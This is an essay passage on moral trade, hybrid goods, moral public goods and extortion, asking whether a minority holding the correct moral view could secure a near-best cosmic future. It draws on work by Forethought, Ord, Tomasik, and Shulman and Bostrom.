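Perhaps people could reach the good without anyone aiming for it. Forethought compares this to a ship whose crew may not care about reaching an island, but may get there anyway if their pay depends on doing their jobs. Adam Smith similarly argued that the butcher, the brewer and the baker provide our dinner out of regard for their own interest. Hardly anyone in history has tried to make the whole world rich, yet people today are vastly richer than their ancestors because trade and cooperation let people enrich others while enriching themselves.

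For self-interest to produce a near-best future in the same way, what is best for each person must also be close to best overall. Forethought describes two assumptions that together could make this true. The first is that a future's value is the total wellbeing in it. The second is that people can tell an experience is good by having it, which is the idea that might have brought Nora and Samuel to agree. Selfish people would then try many experiences, recognise the best ones and seek more of them for themselves, much as altruists would seek them for everyone.

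Even then, the people looking for the best experiences must be able to have them. A bat can't find out what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. If the best experiences require a very different kind of mind, people could create them only for somebody else, and self-interest gives them little reason to do that.

Self-interested people also have little reason to create happy lives that don't benefit them, which on the total view could mean losing most of the future's possible value. They might create miserable digital servants because they find them useful. If nature or beauty has value that isn't good for anyone in particular, they may neglect that too. On some egalitarian views, making well-off people even better off can make the world worse, because it increases inequality.

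People may not even pursue what is best for themselves. If wellbeing is just pleasure, the best life might be that of a machine designed for bliss, and many people would refuse to become one. By contrast, almost everyone can see why money is useful, but Forethought doubts that people acting out of self-interest create as much wealth in the long run as they would if they worked for global wealth the way termites work for their colony.

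Useful things might also be good in themselves. Almost any large project requires knowledge and engineering, and many involve spreading life or building complex systems. If some of these are valuable for their own sake, people will create value while pursuing other goals.

But people who pursue something only because it is useful stop when more of it no longer helps them. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who wants to own as many books as possible, and Bob, who buys books to be well read. Alice will end up with far more books, including many she will never open. If knowledge were the only thing of value, and value grew in proportion to the resources people put into it, a civilisation that put 2% of its resources into research as efficiently as possible would achieve only 2% of the value it could have. On an easygoing view, this might be enough. On other views, some useful things may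 be bad in themselves, or the best things may not be useful for anything else.

### Slow persuasion by a few

A few truth-seekers might also be enough if they gradually influence everyone else. In the comments on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, OscarD hoped this would happen, arguing that even slow, steady pressure can change humanity's shared morality. OscarD thought most people go along with the minimum ethics that polite society requires, so they could improve without searching for moral truth themselves. OscarD distinguished this from moral trade, in which people can cooperate without changing their minds.

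Moorhouse's worry, that bad ideas may spread more easily than good ones, matters more over long periods. If 1% of people hold the correct view and the ratio of believers to non-believers grows by 5% each generation, half of humanity will believe it after about 94 generations. If the ratio shrinks at a similar rate instead, only about one person in 10,000 will believe it by then.

In experiments by Landes and colleagues, good reasons didn't help and absurd ones could hurt. This is only a small hint, but if moral ideas spread in the same way, absurd views may die out while the truth gains no advantage over other views that sound sensible. AI could make moral ideas spread much faster, since whoever shapes a popular system's advice can reach more people in a year than a moral reformer once reached in a lifetime, but this would help people with mistaken views just as much.

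Forethought also warns that some false ideas might be so infectious that almost anyone who considers them adopts them. If such an idea also discouraged people from changing their minds, a civilisation might never give it up.

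## How moral trade could let a minority secure most of what matters

If most people never come to want what is best, a good future may depend on partial convergence, in which only a minority acts on the correct moral view. This minority would need at least about a millionth of all power. Because other people want different things, the minority may be able to trade with them, even though it can't outvote them and probably can't persuade them.

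Moral trade is an exchange that at least one side makes for moral reasons and that each side prefers to no exchange. Ord adds that the two sides must trade because their moral views differ. If two charity directors swap a car for a website redesign because they need different things, he counts this as ordinary trade, even if both think it makes the world better. He calls a moral trade "pure" if both sides think the result is morally better. It is "mixed" if, for example, a vegetarian pays someone to stop eating meat and the other person only wants the money.

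Even people with opposite views can trade. In one of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead. The deal can still make sense if they disagree about which side's campaigners are more effective. Suppose each thinks their own side's are twice as effective as the other's. Each then expects the two original donations to help their cause as much as an unopposed $500 would. They should still make the deal if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

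Trade differs from persuasion in that Rebecca and Christopher still disagree about guns afterwards. In a vote, a majority that hardly cares about an issue can defeat a minority that cares a great deal, but in a trade the minority can offer the majority something in return for getting its way. People can even trade votes. Before the 2000 US presidential election, websites matched Al Gore's supporters in safe states with Ralph Nader's supporters in swing states, and each agreed to vote for the other's candidate. Gore gained votes where they might change the result, and Nader still got votes towards the 5% he needed for federal funding.

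### Where the gains come from

Forethought gives the example of a multi-millionaire who wants to own every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He can't get the coins that museums keep or that owners won't sell for sentimental reasons, but he can buy most of the rest with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because hardly anyone else wants them as much. People with unusual moral aims could similarly get most of what they want if others will sell it cheaply.

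Groups may want different resources. Brian Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines one group that needs planets for their iron and carbon, and another that needs stars for their energy. If each begins with half of the planets and half of the stars, an even split would change nothing, and each group would have half of what it could use. If they trade, the first group gets all the planets and the second gets all the stars.

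Groups may also want resources at different times. Suppose an impatient group values a unit of resources a century from now at a hundredth of a unit today. It would give up 50 units then for one unit now, and a patient group would accept. Patient people could therefore gain influence much faster by trading than by saving for centuries.

Groups can also gain from trade when they have different attitudes to risk. Even a very advanced civilisation may not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Suppose a cautious group wants only one galaxy and has claims to three, each with an independent 50% chance of being empty. It has a one-in-eight chance of getting nothing. A group that cares only about the average number of galaxies it gets could offer one galaxy known to be empty in exchange for all three claims. The cautious group would then be sure of getting what it wants, and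 the other group would get one and a half galaxies on average for the one it gave up.

Investors often trade today because they disagree about what will happen. Forethought expects such disagreements to become rarer when everyone has superintelligent advice, but differences in what people value could last much longer.

### Dividing 20 billion galaxies

In Forethought's main example, the majority keeps the Milky Way for a common-sense utopia and the total utilitarians take all the other galaxies, because the two groups want resources in different places. There are about 20 billion galaxies to divide, so the utilitarians value this future at 0.99999999995 of one in which they got every galaxy.

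How much the majority loses depends on how much it cares about the other galaxies. Suppose it thinks that having all of them as well as the Milky Way would make its future 2% better. Without them, its future is worth 1/1.02, or about 98%, of what it would be with them, so the future is near-best on both views.

The utilitarians still have to offer enough to get this deal. Suppose each group starts with a share of every galaxy equal to its share of power, and the majority thinks each distant galaxy adds the same amount of value. If the utilitarians have 10% of the power, they can exchange their tenth of the Milky Way for the majority's 18 billion distant galaxies. This trade raises the value of the future from 0.1 to almost 1 by the utilitarians' reckoning, and from 0.90 to 0.98 by the majority's.

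A much smaller minority does far worse. With a millionth of the power, the utilitarians have a millionth of the Milky Way to offer. The majority values a distant galaxy at a trillionth of the Milky Way, so this buys at most a million galaxies. The utilitarians end up with about 51 times what they started with, but only 0.005% of the best they could have had. They would need about 2% of all power to buy everything.

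A one-in-a-million minority could get nearly everything by trade only if the majority thought that having all the other galaxies would improve its future by less than about a millionth, or if the minority had something else to offer. Many people may care that little about places they will never visit, but others may have moral views about what happens there. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar deal in which environmentalists keep Earth and utilitarians spread to distant galaxies. If the environmentalists also wanted distant planets left untouched, they would ask for more in return. If both groups had linear views, so that each wanted every galaxy for its own purposes, most of the gains from trade could disappear.

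A deal that satisfies both groups makes the future near-best only if at least one of them is right, or nearly right, about what is good. Ord warns that a trade could be bad according to people who took no part in it, or according to the correct moral view, even if nobody holds that view. He thinks trade is unlikely to make the world worse overall, because people's moral views probably cluster around the truth. That is a reason to expect trade to improve the future, but on a fussy view, roughly correct moral views may not be enough to make it near-best.

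### Compromise between rivals for power

Tomasik's essay is about groups that haven't yet agreed who owns what. He imagines deep ecologists and animal welfarists racing to build an AI that will let the winner control the future. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while the animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals even if most wild habitats disappear. Each group has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each has an expected value of 50.

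The two sides could agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They could keep some of every species and replace other animals with lifelike robots that don't suffer. Tomasik supposes that both sides might value this compromise at about 60. Both would then prefer it to the race, because 60 for certain is better than an even chance of 100 or nothing.

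The bargain depends on each side's chance of winning, so a group with only a 10% chance should expect far less favourable terms. Tomasik says that "might makes right" in such deals and sees no way to avoid this. Holding the correct moral view would give a group no extra bargaining power.

Some groups would rather fight than compromise. A group might think, for example, that the value of a giant happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all resources would then give it only a quarter of the greatest possible value, while an even chance of getting everything would have an expected value of half. Tomasik thinks such groups are rare. People with modest wants have the most to gain from compromise. Someone who wants only one immortal copy of herself cares mainly about whether the deal goes through, and satisfying her would take almost nothing from the others.

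Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, propose a compromise between humans and "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that could get vastly more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For a total utilitarian, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human point of view, they think it may be over 90% as good as giving humans everything.

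The 99.99% figure follows from the split, but the 90% is a judgement about how quickly extra wealth stops mattering to humans. That judgement seems plausible, since 0.01% of 20 billion galaxies is two million. Tomasik argues that rivals should compromise because fighting is worse for both. Shulman and Bostrom share that reason, but also see the split as a way to respect different moral views and to hedge against being wrong about ethics.

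### What everyone values and nobody pays for

In these deals, each side gives up something it cares about less than the other side does. But people can also fail to get something they all value because each leaves it to the others. Christiano (2020), in *Moral public goods*, imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants, and an extra dollar therefore does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble. Each noble cares as much about all the peasants together as about themselves, so cares a millionth as much about any one peasant.

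If a noble gives a dollar to a peasant, the gift is worth 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or a hundredth, as much to the noble as the dollar they lose, so no noble gives anything. But if a tax takes a dollar from every noble, the peasants get $1,000, which is worth ten times as much to each noble as the dollar they paid. All the nobles could therefore support the tax.

Christiano calls help for the peasants a moral public good. People value it for moral reasons, and they get what they want whether or not they helped to pay. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies the idea to space. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something they all value, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as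 a galaxy of flourishing civilisations.

Without a trade, they all choose the simulations. If they all switch, each person loses one galaxy worth 1,000 to them and gains a million galaxies worth 1 each, so everyone is a thousand times better off by their own values. With only 500 owners, the switch would leave them all worse off.

Cooperation of this kind could weaken the earlier worry about rich people with endless selfish wants. The previous section described someone who gave nothing away because they got 1.1 units of value from a dollar spent on collecting galaxies and only 1 unit from a dollar spent on other people. If two such collectors agreed to match each other's gifts to the same people, each dollar one gave would add a dollar from the other. Giving a dollar would then be worth 2 units to each of them, so both would give.

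But each collector would do better still if only the other one gave. People could try to solve this with an assurance contract, under which signers give only if enough others sign. If the contract requires everyone to sign, a single refusal voids it. If it requires 90%, people will be tempted not to sign in the hope that enough others do.

Forethought modelled contracts with the 90% threshold. With 1,000 people who each valued the shared good 1% as much as their private one, the contract succeeded about 33% of the time. With 100 million people who valued it 0.1% as much, it succeeded 99% of the time. When they valued it only 0.001% as much, it almost never succeeded, though a successful contract would have given each signer a benefit worth $900 for every $1.

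These figures come from a simple model in which people decide once, at the same time, without seeing what others do. Repeated contracts might work better, but Forethought hasn't found a reliable voluntary method and favours governments that can tax people to fund the goods they vote for. Under taxation, though, some people will pay for things they don't value, while the goods a minority cares about will go unfunded.

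Forethought also considers cooperation between people who can never meet. If the universe contains vast numbers of beings who reason alike, someone who chooses the shared good has evidence that many of the others will choose it too. Someone who doesn't contribute can't expect the others to. This reasoning could lead even a dictator to cooperate, but only one who accepts the disputed theory that such evidence is a reason to act.

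Making shared goods cheaper may not change how people spend. Forethought notes that people today often seem to give away a fixed share of their money regardless of how much good it does, and such people wouldn't give more if others matched their donations.

People may also cooperate on the wrong goods. A nationalist who values help for their country 100 times as much as help for everyone will prefer a deal with a billion fellow citizens to a deal with all ten billion people, because 100 × 1 billion is ten times as much as 1 × 10 billion. Similarly, if most people favor human-like minds, they may fill the galaxies with happy humans even though other minds could have flourished far more.

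### What trade requires

For moral trade to work on a large scale, people need secure claims to what they trade, agreements that others will keep, easy ways to bargain, and honest information about what everyone values. Advanced AI could make each of these conditions easier or harder to meet.

Nobody will trade for a galaxy that a stronger group can take. Great wealth might make claims more secure, because stronger groups would give up relatively little by leaving small groups alone. LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) predicts that liberal institutions, which survived the Industrial Revolution, electrification and the atomic age, will remain powerful through the AI transition. But economies still needed human workers during those earlier changes. And if one group wins the kind of race Tomasik describes, it won't need to trade with anyone.

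Shulman and Bostrom think a good split between humans and digital minds is easier to imagine than to maintain. A fast-growing digital population could vote to take back the humans' 0.01%. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to protect the arrangement. They think this could be a defensible compromise, but also ask whether it is wrong to design minds to consent.

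Agreements are hard to enforce if the two sides can't see what each other is doing. In Ord's main example, Victoria gives money to fight poverty and Paul becomes a vegetarian in return, but she can't watch everything he eats. Ord suggests that traders could check on each other, renew the deal regularly or deposit money that they would lose if they cheated. He notes that consequentialists may need such safeguards most, because their theory usually tells them to break a deal if nobody can enforce it and their reputation won't suffer. This problem applies to the utilitarian minority in the galaxy example.

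Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make "iron-clad" contracts possible, but distance could make compliance hard to check. Tomasik considers the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light-years across. Delegates sent as signals from its edge would take 55 million years to reach a congress at the centre, and the decision would take another 55 million years to get back. The inhabitants of a galaxy who broke the agreement could also destroy any inspectors sent there.

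Tomasik therefore thinks it would be easiest to divide the universe before the first ships leave. Each group could get its own region, or every ship could carry the same agreed mix of projects, so that no group would gain by settling more than its share. This works only if the AI systems on board keep their goals for billions of years, which he thinks would be very hard.

Bargaining can fail even when a good deal exists, and there are still hardly any markets for moral trade. In 2012, a website called Repledge planned to let Republican and Democratic donors cancel out each other's gifts and send the money to charity instead. The Federal Election Commission split 3–3 when the founder asked for advice, and the site closed before making any swaps, apparently because of unresolved legal questions.

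AI delegates could find many more deals and negotiate them with almost no effort. They might also make some deals possible that look impossible at first. Suppose two people could each do 10 units of good on their own projects. If they work together on one person's project, that person counts the result as 16 and the other counts it as 8, so the other would rather work alone. But if they toss a coin to choose the project, each expects 12. Ord suggests lotteries like this, or a side payment to the person who joins the other's project.

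Some people, though, refuse to bargain over what they hold sacred. Tomasik notes that offering them money can make them less willing to compromise, but they may give up one sacred thing for another. Faster negotiation won't persuade people who find the offer itself insulting.

The hardest condition may be honesty about values. Victoria's deal achieves little if Paul was going to become a vegetarian anyway, and even Paul may not know whether he was. Paid deals also create bad incentives. In Ord's example, someone who thinks animals don't matter starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord accepts that this could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas, but he doubts that it would make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers they thought did more harm than good. That may be too hopeful, since each offer could be worth making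 on its own even if all the offers together encouraged many more people to eat meat.

AI might help moral trade by checking what people really value and what they valued in the past, but it might also let them change their values to get a better deal. Forethought describes people who expect to be asked to help fund a shared good and alter their own minds to stop caring about it. The others then have to pay for it, unless they do the same, in which case nobody pays. A group could also adopt a harmful aim so that others would pay it to stop, which is close to extortion. The organiser of a shared fund could promise in advance to include everyone who had ever cared about the good, and to cancel the deal if any of them refused. But people who wanted to avoid paying would then try to change their values before the organiser could make that promise.

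## What happens when rival views want the same resources

In the earlier examples, a minority could trade for most of the galaxies because the majority hardly wanted them. Trade is much harder when both sides hold linear views and care equally about every time and place. Suppose one group wants to fill every galaxy with blissful minds and another wants to fill every galaxy with wise ones, and neither sees any value in what the other would create. When a galaxy changes hands, one side loses as much as the other gains. Each group cares only about the expected number of galaxies it gets, so neither gains by trading nearby galaxies for distant ones, earlier ones for later ones, or safe bets for risky ones.

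Rival groups could still gain from trade if they needed different materials. Tomasik intended his example of trading planets for stars to cover such groups. But two groups that both want to build minds will probably need mostly the same materials.

Such contests may become common. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many groups to value resources linearly once they have satisfied their other wants. Forethought also expects people whose wants level off to sell most of what they own. Like the cautious group in the previous section, they would swap risky claims to distant galaxies for a safe one near Earth. These trades could therefore leave most of the universe to the groups that find it hardest to trade with one another.

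### Sharing a galaxy instead of dividing it

Two groups that want the same galaxy may be able to use it together. Forethought calls two views "resource-compatible" if the same resources can satisfy both almost fully, even when the best use on one view is mostly worthless on the other. A use that scores well on both is a "hybrid good". For example, hedonists care only about bliss, while people who believe in an objective list of goods might care mainly about wisdom. They could agree to create a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise.

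A hybrid is better the more of its resources serve both goals at once. Suppose a blissful mind takes 10 units of resources to build, and so does a wise one. If 8 of those units go to things that both kinds of mind need, such as energy and memory, a mind that is both blissful and wise takes 8 + 2 + 2 = 12 units. A galaxy of these minds contains 10/12, or 83%, as much bliss as a galaxy of purely blissful minds, and 83% as much wisdom as a galaxy of purely wise ones. If the two kinds of mind have no needs in common, the combined mind takes 20 units and both figures fall to 50%, which is what each group would get by dividing the galaxy in half.

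A simple model, which is not Forethought's, shows how good a hybrid must be for trade to give a minority a near-best future on its own view. Group A holds a share s of all resources, and Group B holds the rest. A pure use is worth 1 per unit to the group that favours it and 0 to the other, while a hybrid use is worth h per unit to both. Without a trade, the future is worth s on A's view. Suppose A captures all the gains from trade, leaving B exactly as well off as before.

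A begins by putting all its resources into the hybrid, which gives B a benefit of s·h. In return, B switches some of its own resources to the hybrid. Each unit it switches costs it 1 − h, so it can switch s·h/(1 − h) units before it has used up the benefit. The hybrid then takes up s/(1 − h) of all resources, and since each unit is worth h to A, the future is worth

s·h/(1 − h)

on A's view. The formula applies until the hybrid fills the universe, at which point A has h. (If A starts with more than 1 − h, it can keep some resources for its own pure use and end up slightly above h.)

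| Value of the hybrid to each group (h) | A's result if it starts with 10% | Share A needs to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 0.23 | 21% |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 5.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.5% |

Suppose group A holds a tenth of all resources and can combine some of them with a rival's to make a hybrid that serves both groups' goals. A can achieve half of what it would with all resources only if the hybrid is worth about 83% as much to each group as spending the same resources on its own goal alone. For that, about 80% of the resources needed for either goal must also serve the other. If the hybrid is worth half as much or less, A gains nothing from it and the groups may as well act separately. A group with a millionth of all resources would need a hybrid worth 99.9998% as much to both sides to achieve half of what it would with all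 resources.

Real bargains would usually be less generous to A, because B would want some of the gains. Suppose h is 0.9 and each side gets half of its maximum possible gain. A then rises from 0.1 to 0.5 instead of 0.9, and B rises from 0.9 to about 0.94. So even an excellent hybrid would leave A's future on the border of mostly great.

### Whether good hybrids are likely

Forethought doubts that linear views will often have good hybrids, because the most efficient way to produce value on each view is probably very specific. For example, the most efficient way to produce bliss might be a brief, simple experience, while a wise mind might need a long life and many memories, so producing the two together would save few resources.

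*Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, an essay about choosing between charitable causes, supports this doubt. Even when two measures are correlated, as benefits to the global poor and benefits to the far future generally are, the option that scores highest on one is unlikely to score highest on the other, partly because there are trade-offs between them.

A hybrid only has to be good enough on both views, though, rather than the best use on both. Many options might be good enough if value falls off slowly below the top, so Forethought's argument again depends on the fat tail. If the second-best way to produce bliss is half as good as the best, no hybrid can be worth more than 0.5 to a hedonist.

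Tomasik is more hopeful. He imagines a curve showing the best combinations that two groups can achieve, with one group's satisfaction on each axis. Unless their values are exact opposites, he expects the curve to bulge outwards, because each side can first give up whatever it cares about least. This is why both sides gained in his example of the deep ecologists and animal welfarists.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) shows how both could be right. If the curve is smooth and each group has so far pursued only its own goals, a group loses almost nothing by making a small first concession, just as a step away from the top of a rounded hill barely lowers you. The groups can therefore nearly always gain something by trading. But if the curve bends sharply near the starting point, the worthwhile concessions run out almost at once and "barely any trade is possible".

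Nora and Samuel, the two utilitarians who wanted minds of very different sizes, may be in this position. Each thinks the other's choice is worth only 0.05 as much as their own. Suppose they could build minds of any size in between, and that value for each of them falls along a bell curve as the size moves away from their ideal. Halving the distance from the ideal on such a curve changes the value to its fourth root, so a mind halfway between their ideals is worth 0.05^(1/4), or about 0.47, to each. If they split the galaxies equally and each built their own favourite minds, each would get 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525, so both would do better by dividing the galaxies than by filling them all with halfway minds.

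Nora and Samuel agree on nearly everything, so they care about the same feature, but they want it set differently. The hedonists and the lovers of wisdom care about different features that one mind can have together. Forethought describes Nora and Samuel's kind of conflict as a possible "narcissism of small differences". In its example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, and they agree that nobody can worship both at once. Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie's view is more like Bob's, but she can probably gain more by trading with Claudia. For instance, they might agree to hold Annie's services in forests that nobody is allowed to cut down.

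People who come close to the correct view might therefore be the hardest for its supporters to trade with, which would make partial agreement less useful than it sounds. If reflection brings everyone to some form of utilitarianism but leaves them divided over which experiences are best, they could lose the differences that made trade easy while still disagreeing enough to need it.

A cheap concession can also greatly improve the world without bringing it near the best. Forethought suggests that a minority who care about digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat them better. If decent treatment costs the majority only 1% of what these minds produce, the deal should be easy to make and could prevent enormous suffering. But on a linear view, minds designed for work might still produce only a small fraction of the value of minds designed to flourish.

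Hybrids become harder to find as the number of groups grows. Forethought points out that two people who each own a galaxy can at most double what they have by making both galaxies suit both of them. A hundredfold gain would require a hybrid that was nearly ideal on a hundred views. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 groups hold 1% of resources each, and that a hybrid loses 5% of its value for every extra view it has to suit. One hybrid for everybody would be worth only 0.95⁹⁹, or about 0.006, to each group, which is less than the 0.01 it started with. The best option would be to form coalitions of about 20 groups, which would still give each group only about 0.075.

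More groups also mean more possible partners. In the comments on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, Moorhouse suggested that this might help even people with linear views, though he said he hadn't thought it through and could be wrong. If 1 in 20 pairs of views is highly compatible, a group with 20 potential partners has a 64% chance of finding at least one match, and a group with 100 has a 99% chance. But a match with one small group doesn't achieve much. If two groups with 1% of the resources each pool them to create a hybrid worth 0.9 to both, each ends up with a value of only 0.018.

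### How much the correct view starts with

If good hybrids are rare, trade won't increase a small group's share of the resources owned by linear groups by much. Then, if the correct view is linear, the value of the future on that view will depend heavily on how much its supporters control before bargaining starts.

Forethought roughly guesses that altruists are about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences of any kind, who would always want more galaxies, as they are among people in general. For example, if 1% of all people are altruists, then about 10% of people with linear preferences are. If all altruists have linear preferences, this guess implies that about one person in ten has linear preferences.

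Altruists' share of the people with linear preferences matters more than their share of the whole population, because people without linear preferences may sell their distant galaxies cheaply. If the tenth of the population with linear preferences buys nearly everything and divides it equally, altruists go from 1% of all resources to about 10%. After that, they can trade only with people who want every galaxy as much as they do.

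Altruists also disagree with one another, so not all of their 10% goes to the correct view. If a fifth of them eventually reach that view, it starts with 2%. A hybrid worth 0.6 to both sides would raise this only to 3%, and the future would be mostly great only if h, the hybrid's value to each side, were above about 0.96.

The tenfold factor could easily be wrong. Forethought bases it on how few people today have values on a cosmic scale, and on how unusually likely those people are to be altruists. But enormous wealth could leave many more people with only linear wants left to satisfy, including selfish wants. If half of the population came to have linear preferences and altruists remained at 1% of the population, altruists would make up 2% of people with linear preferences, down from 10%.

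Long reflection could change the ratio in either direction. Forethought expects that it might make linear views, on which value grows linearly with population, more common. Its reason is that, on standard assumptions, only these views make the value of doing good here independent of how much good there is in distant galaxies or the remote past. People who find this persuasive might become altruists with linear views, which would raise the altruists' share. But they could still disagree about which lives to create, because the argument is only about how value grows with population.

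### Ways that rivals could become easier to satisfy

The model assumes that each group is certain of its own view. Suppose instead that Group B thinks A has a 20% chance of being right, and that the stakes are equal on both views. For B, a pure use that suits only its own view has an expected value of 0.8, while a hybrid worth 0.9 on both views has an expected value of 0.9. B would then choose the hybrid for all its resources, even if A had nothing to offer in return.

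This works only if the hybrid is already good. If h is 0.6, B does better by backing its own view, unless its members divide their resources between the views they take seriously. Forethought describes a model in which two "sub-agents" with different aims bargain over what a person does. Under some assumptions about those aims, each sub-agent gets a fixed share of the person's resources, however rich the person becomes. Forethought applies the model to conflicts between personal and shared goals, but it could also apply to conflicts between two moral views. If B's members gave a fifth of their resources to A's cause, A would go from 0.1 to 0.28.

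Uncertainty helps the correct view only if other people take that view seriously. If the correct view is as strange as some moral realists expect, most people may never have considered it. By the time people divide up the galaxies, long reflection with superintelligent help may also have left them much surer of their own opinions, whether or not they are right.

A taste for variety could also make rivals more generous. Tomasik mentions people who would like the universe to contain a mixture of interesting patterns. They might be fairly happy with a universe divided among many groups, since it would already be varied. Supporters of MacAskill's saturation view would want some blissful minds and some wise ones, and would not mind giving up a galaxy that nearly repeated another. But if there are enough different forms of life to fill every galaxy, these supporters may have little to spare. A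 taste for variety also does nothing to settle a dispute between two groups that each want endless copies of a single kind of mind.

Even total utilitarians might value each extra galaxy less than the last if they were mainly looking for a way to create infinite value or trading with distant civilisations. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the same could be true of trade with beings who may be simulating our universe. Suppose 1% of the galaxies is enough for 95% of what such a project could ever achieve. A group with 10% of the galaxies could then reach a near-best future on its own view without help, and could sell most of its galaxies to others.

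MacAskill and Moorhouse leave these ideas for later research and warn that returns might not diminish after all. If infinite value is possible, then on some ways of comparing infinite amounts, a utilitarian would still want to create as much of it as they could. Every galaxy would then matter to the utilitarian again, so the original conflict over resources would return.

Forethought thinks people with linear preferences can usually gain more by funding something they all value a little than by looking for hybrids. The million galaxy owners in the previous section did this when they funded flourishing civilisations instead of simulations of themselves. Such deals get better as more people join, whereas hybrids get harder to design.

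But a large gain from trade can still leave the future far from the best. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that what ultimately matters is how good the world is after the trade, on the correct view, rather than how much the trade improved it. Each owner values a galaxy of simulations of themselves at 1,000, so their best outcome is a million such galaxies, worth a billion. The deal gives them a million galaxies worth 1 each, or a million in total. This is a thousand times better than what they had before, but only 0.001 of the value of their best outcome.

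The deal could still produce a near-best future if the owners are wrong about the value of their simulations and the shared good is close to the best use of a galaxy. Forethought sees some reason to hope for this if moral realism is true, because many people might then place at least a little value on whatever is impartially best. Even a weak preference for the impartially best could determine how most of the universe's resources are used, if enough people had it and could agree on what the best use was.

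## Threats, and the verdict for each type of moral view

People who bargain over their values learn what others want and what others can't bear. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. She threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless he gives her some of his resources. She would have no reason to do this if Bob didn't mind.

If Bob gives in, Alice uses his resources for something he doesn't value. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, she makes animals suffer that she would otherwise have left alone. Unless she is bluffing, he is worse off either way than if she had never existed. In an ordinary trade, by contrast, either side can refuse and be no worse off than before.

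*Extortion and trade negotiations* makes this distinction precise by comparing each outcome with a default, which is what would happen if nobody made a threat. A demand is extortion if:

- the extorter does best when the victim gives in
- giving in leaves the victim worse off than the default
- carrying out the threat leaves the victim worse off than the default
- carrying out the threat also leaves the extorter worse off than the default, and worse off than backing down

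A seller who threatens to walk away isn't an extorter, because the buyer would then be no worse off than under the default.

In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice has a button that costs her $500 to press and destroys all of Bob's money. She demands $1,000 not to press it.

| Outcome | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
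| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

Even if Bob doubts that Alice would waste $500, refusing costs him more on average than paying if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that she would. If Alice always carries out her threats, she makes a profit as long as more than a third of her victims pay.

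Alice could instead threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to withhold some good she could easily do. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry less about these threats because they think threatening a specific harm usually gives an extorter more leverage for the same resources. But they note that the law today offers fewer remedies against threats to withhold a good.

### What threats would cost

Suppose nine in ten of Alice's victims pay. Victims then lose an average of $900 in payments and $1,000 in destroyed money, so the few threats she carries out do more damage than all the successful ones.

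Extortion transfers resources to people who will use them for other ends. If the correct view is linear and its supporters lose half of their resources this way, they can achieve only half as much. When extorters carry out their threats, they also create things that the correct view may count as terrible. Because they choose whatever their victims hate most, they may produce bad outcomes far more efficiently than people who cause suffering through neglect.

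Let s be the share of all resources that people spend on executed threats, and let w be how much harm a unit of resources does there, compared with the good it does in its best use. If everything else goes to the best use, the future is worth

(1 − s) − w × s.

With s at 1%, the future is worth 0.98 if bads and goods weigh equally, 0.89 if bads weigh 10 times as much, and −0.01 if they weigh 100 times as much. Bads could weigh more because suffering matters more than happiness, or because intense suffering takes fewer resources to produce than intense happiness. MacAskill estimates in draft work that someone unsure about ethics should give bads about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods.

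Threats matter even more if supporters of the correct moral view control few resources. If they control 10% of all resources, everyone else's projects are worthless on that view, and bads weigh 10 times as much as goods, then spending 1% of all resources on executed threats cancels out everything the supporters achieve.

Nobody knows how common executed threats would be. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't looked closely at the issue and that little has been published on it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. One reason for hope is that an executed threat is bad for both sides. If Alice and Bob could predict each other perfectly, she wouldn't threaten him knowing he would refuse, and he would give in if he knew she would carry out the threat. But people may misjudge each other, and an extorter may carry out a threat to deter others from refusing.

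### Whether people with the correct view are easier to exploit

Forethought suggests that people who hold the correct view may be less willing to threaten others. They could then lose most of their resources to extortion, even if nobody carried out a threat. They may also care about more things that others can use against them. If Bob cares about animals, for example, Alice can put pressure on him by mistreating animals in any galaxy she controls, whereas somebody who cares only about their own comfort is vulnerable only where they live.

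However, this depends on which view is correct. People who believe in strict duties might refuse to make threats, but a strict maximiser who was right about the good might make them whenever doing so produced more good. People who care about the long run also have a reason not to give in, since each concession encourages the next threat. The extorter's situation matters as well as the victim's values. According to *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, extortion works well only if, among other things, the extorter can gain a lot compared with what they can lose. Allies who would punish Alice for threatening Bob could therefore protect him, however much he cares about animals.

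### Refusing to pay and banning threats

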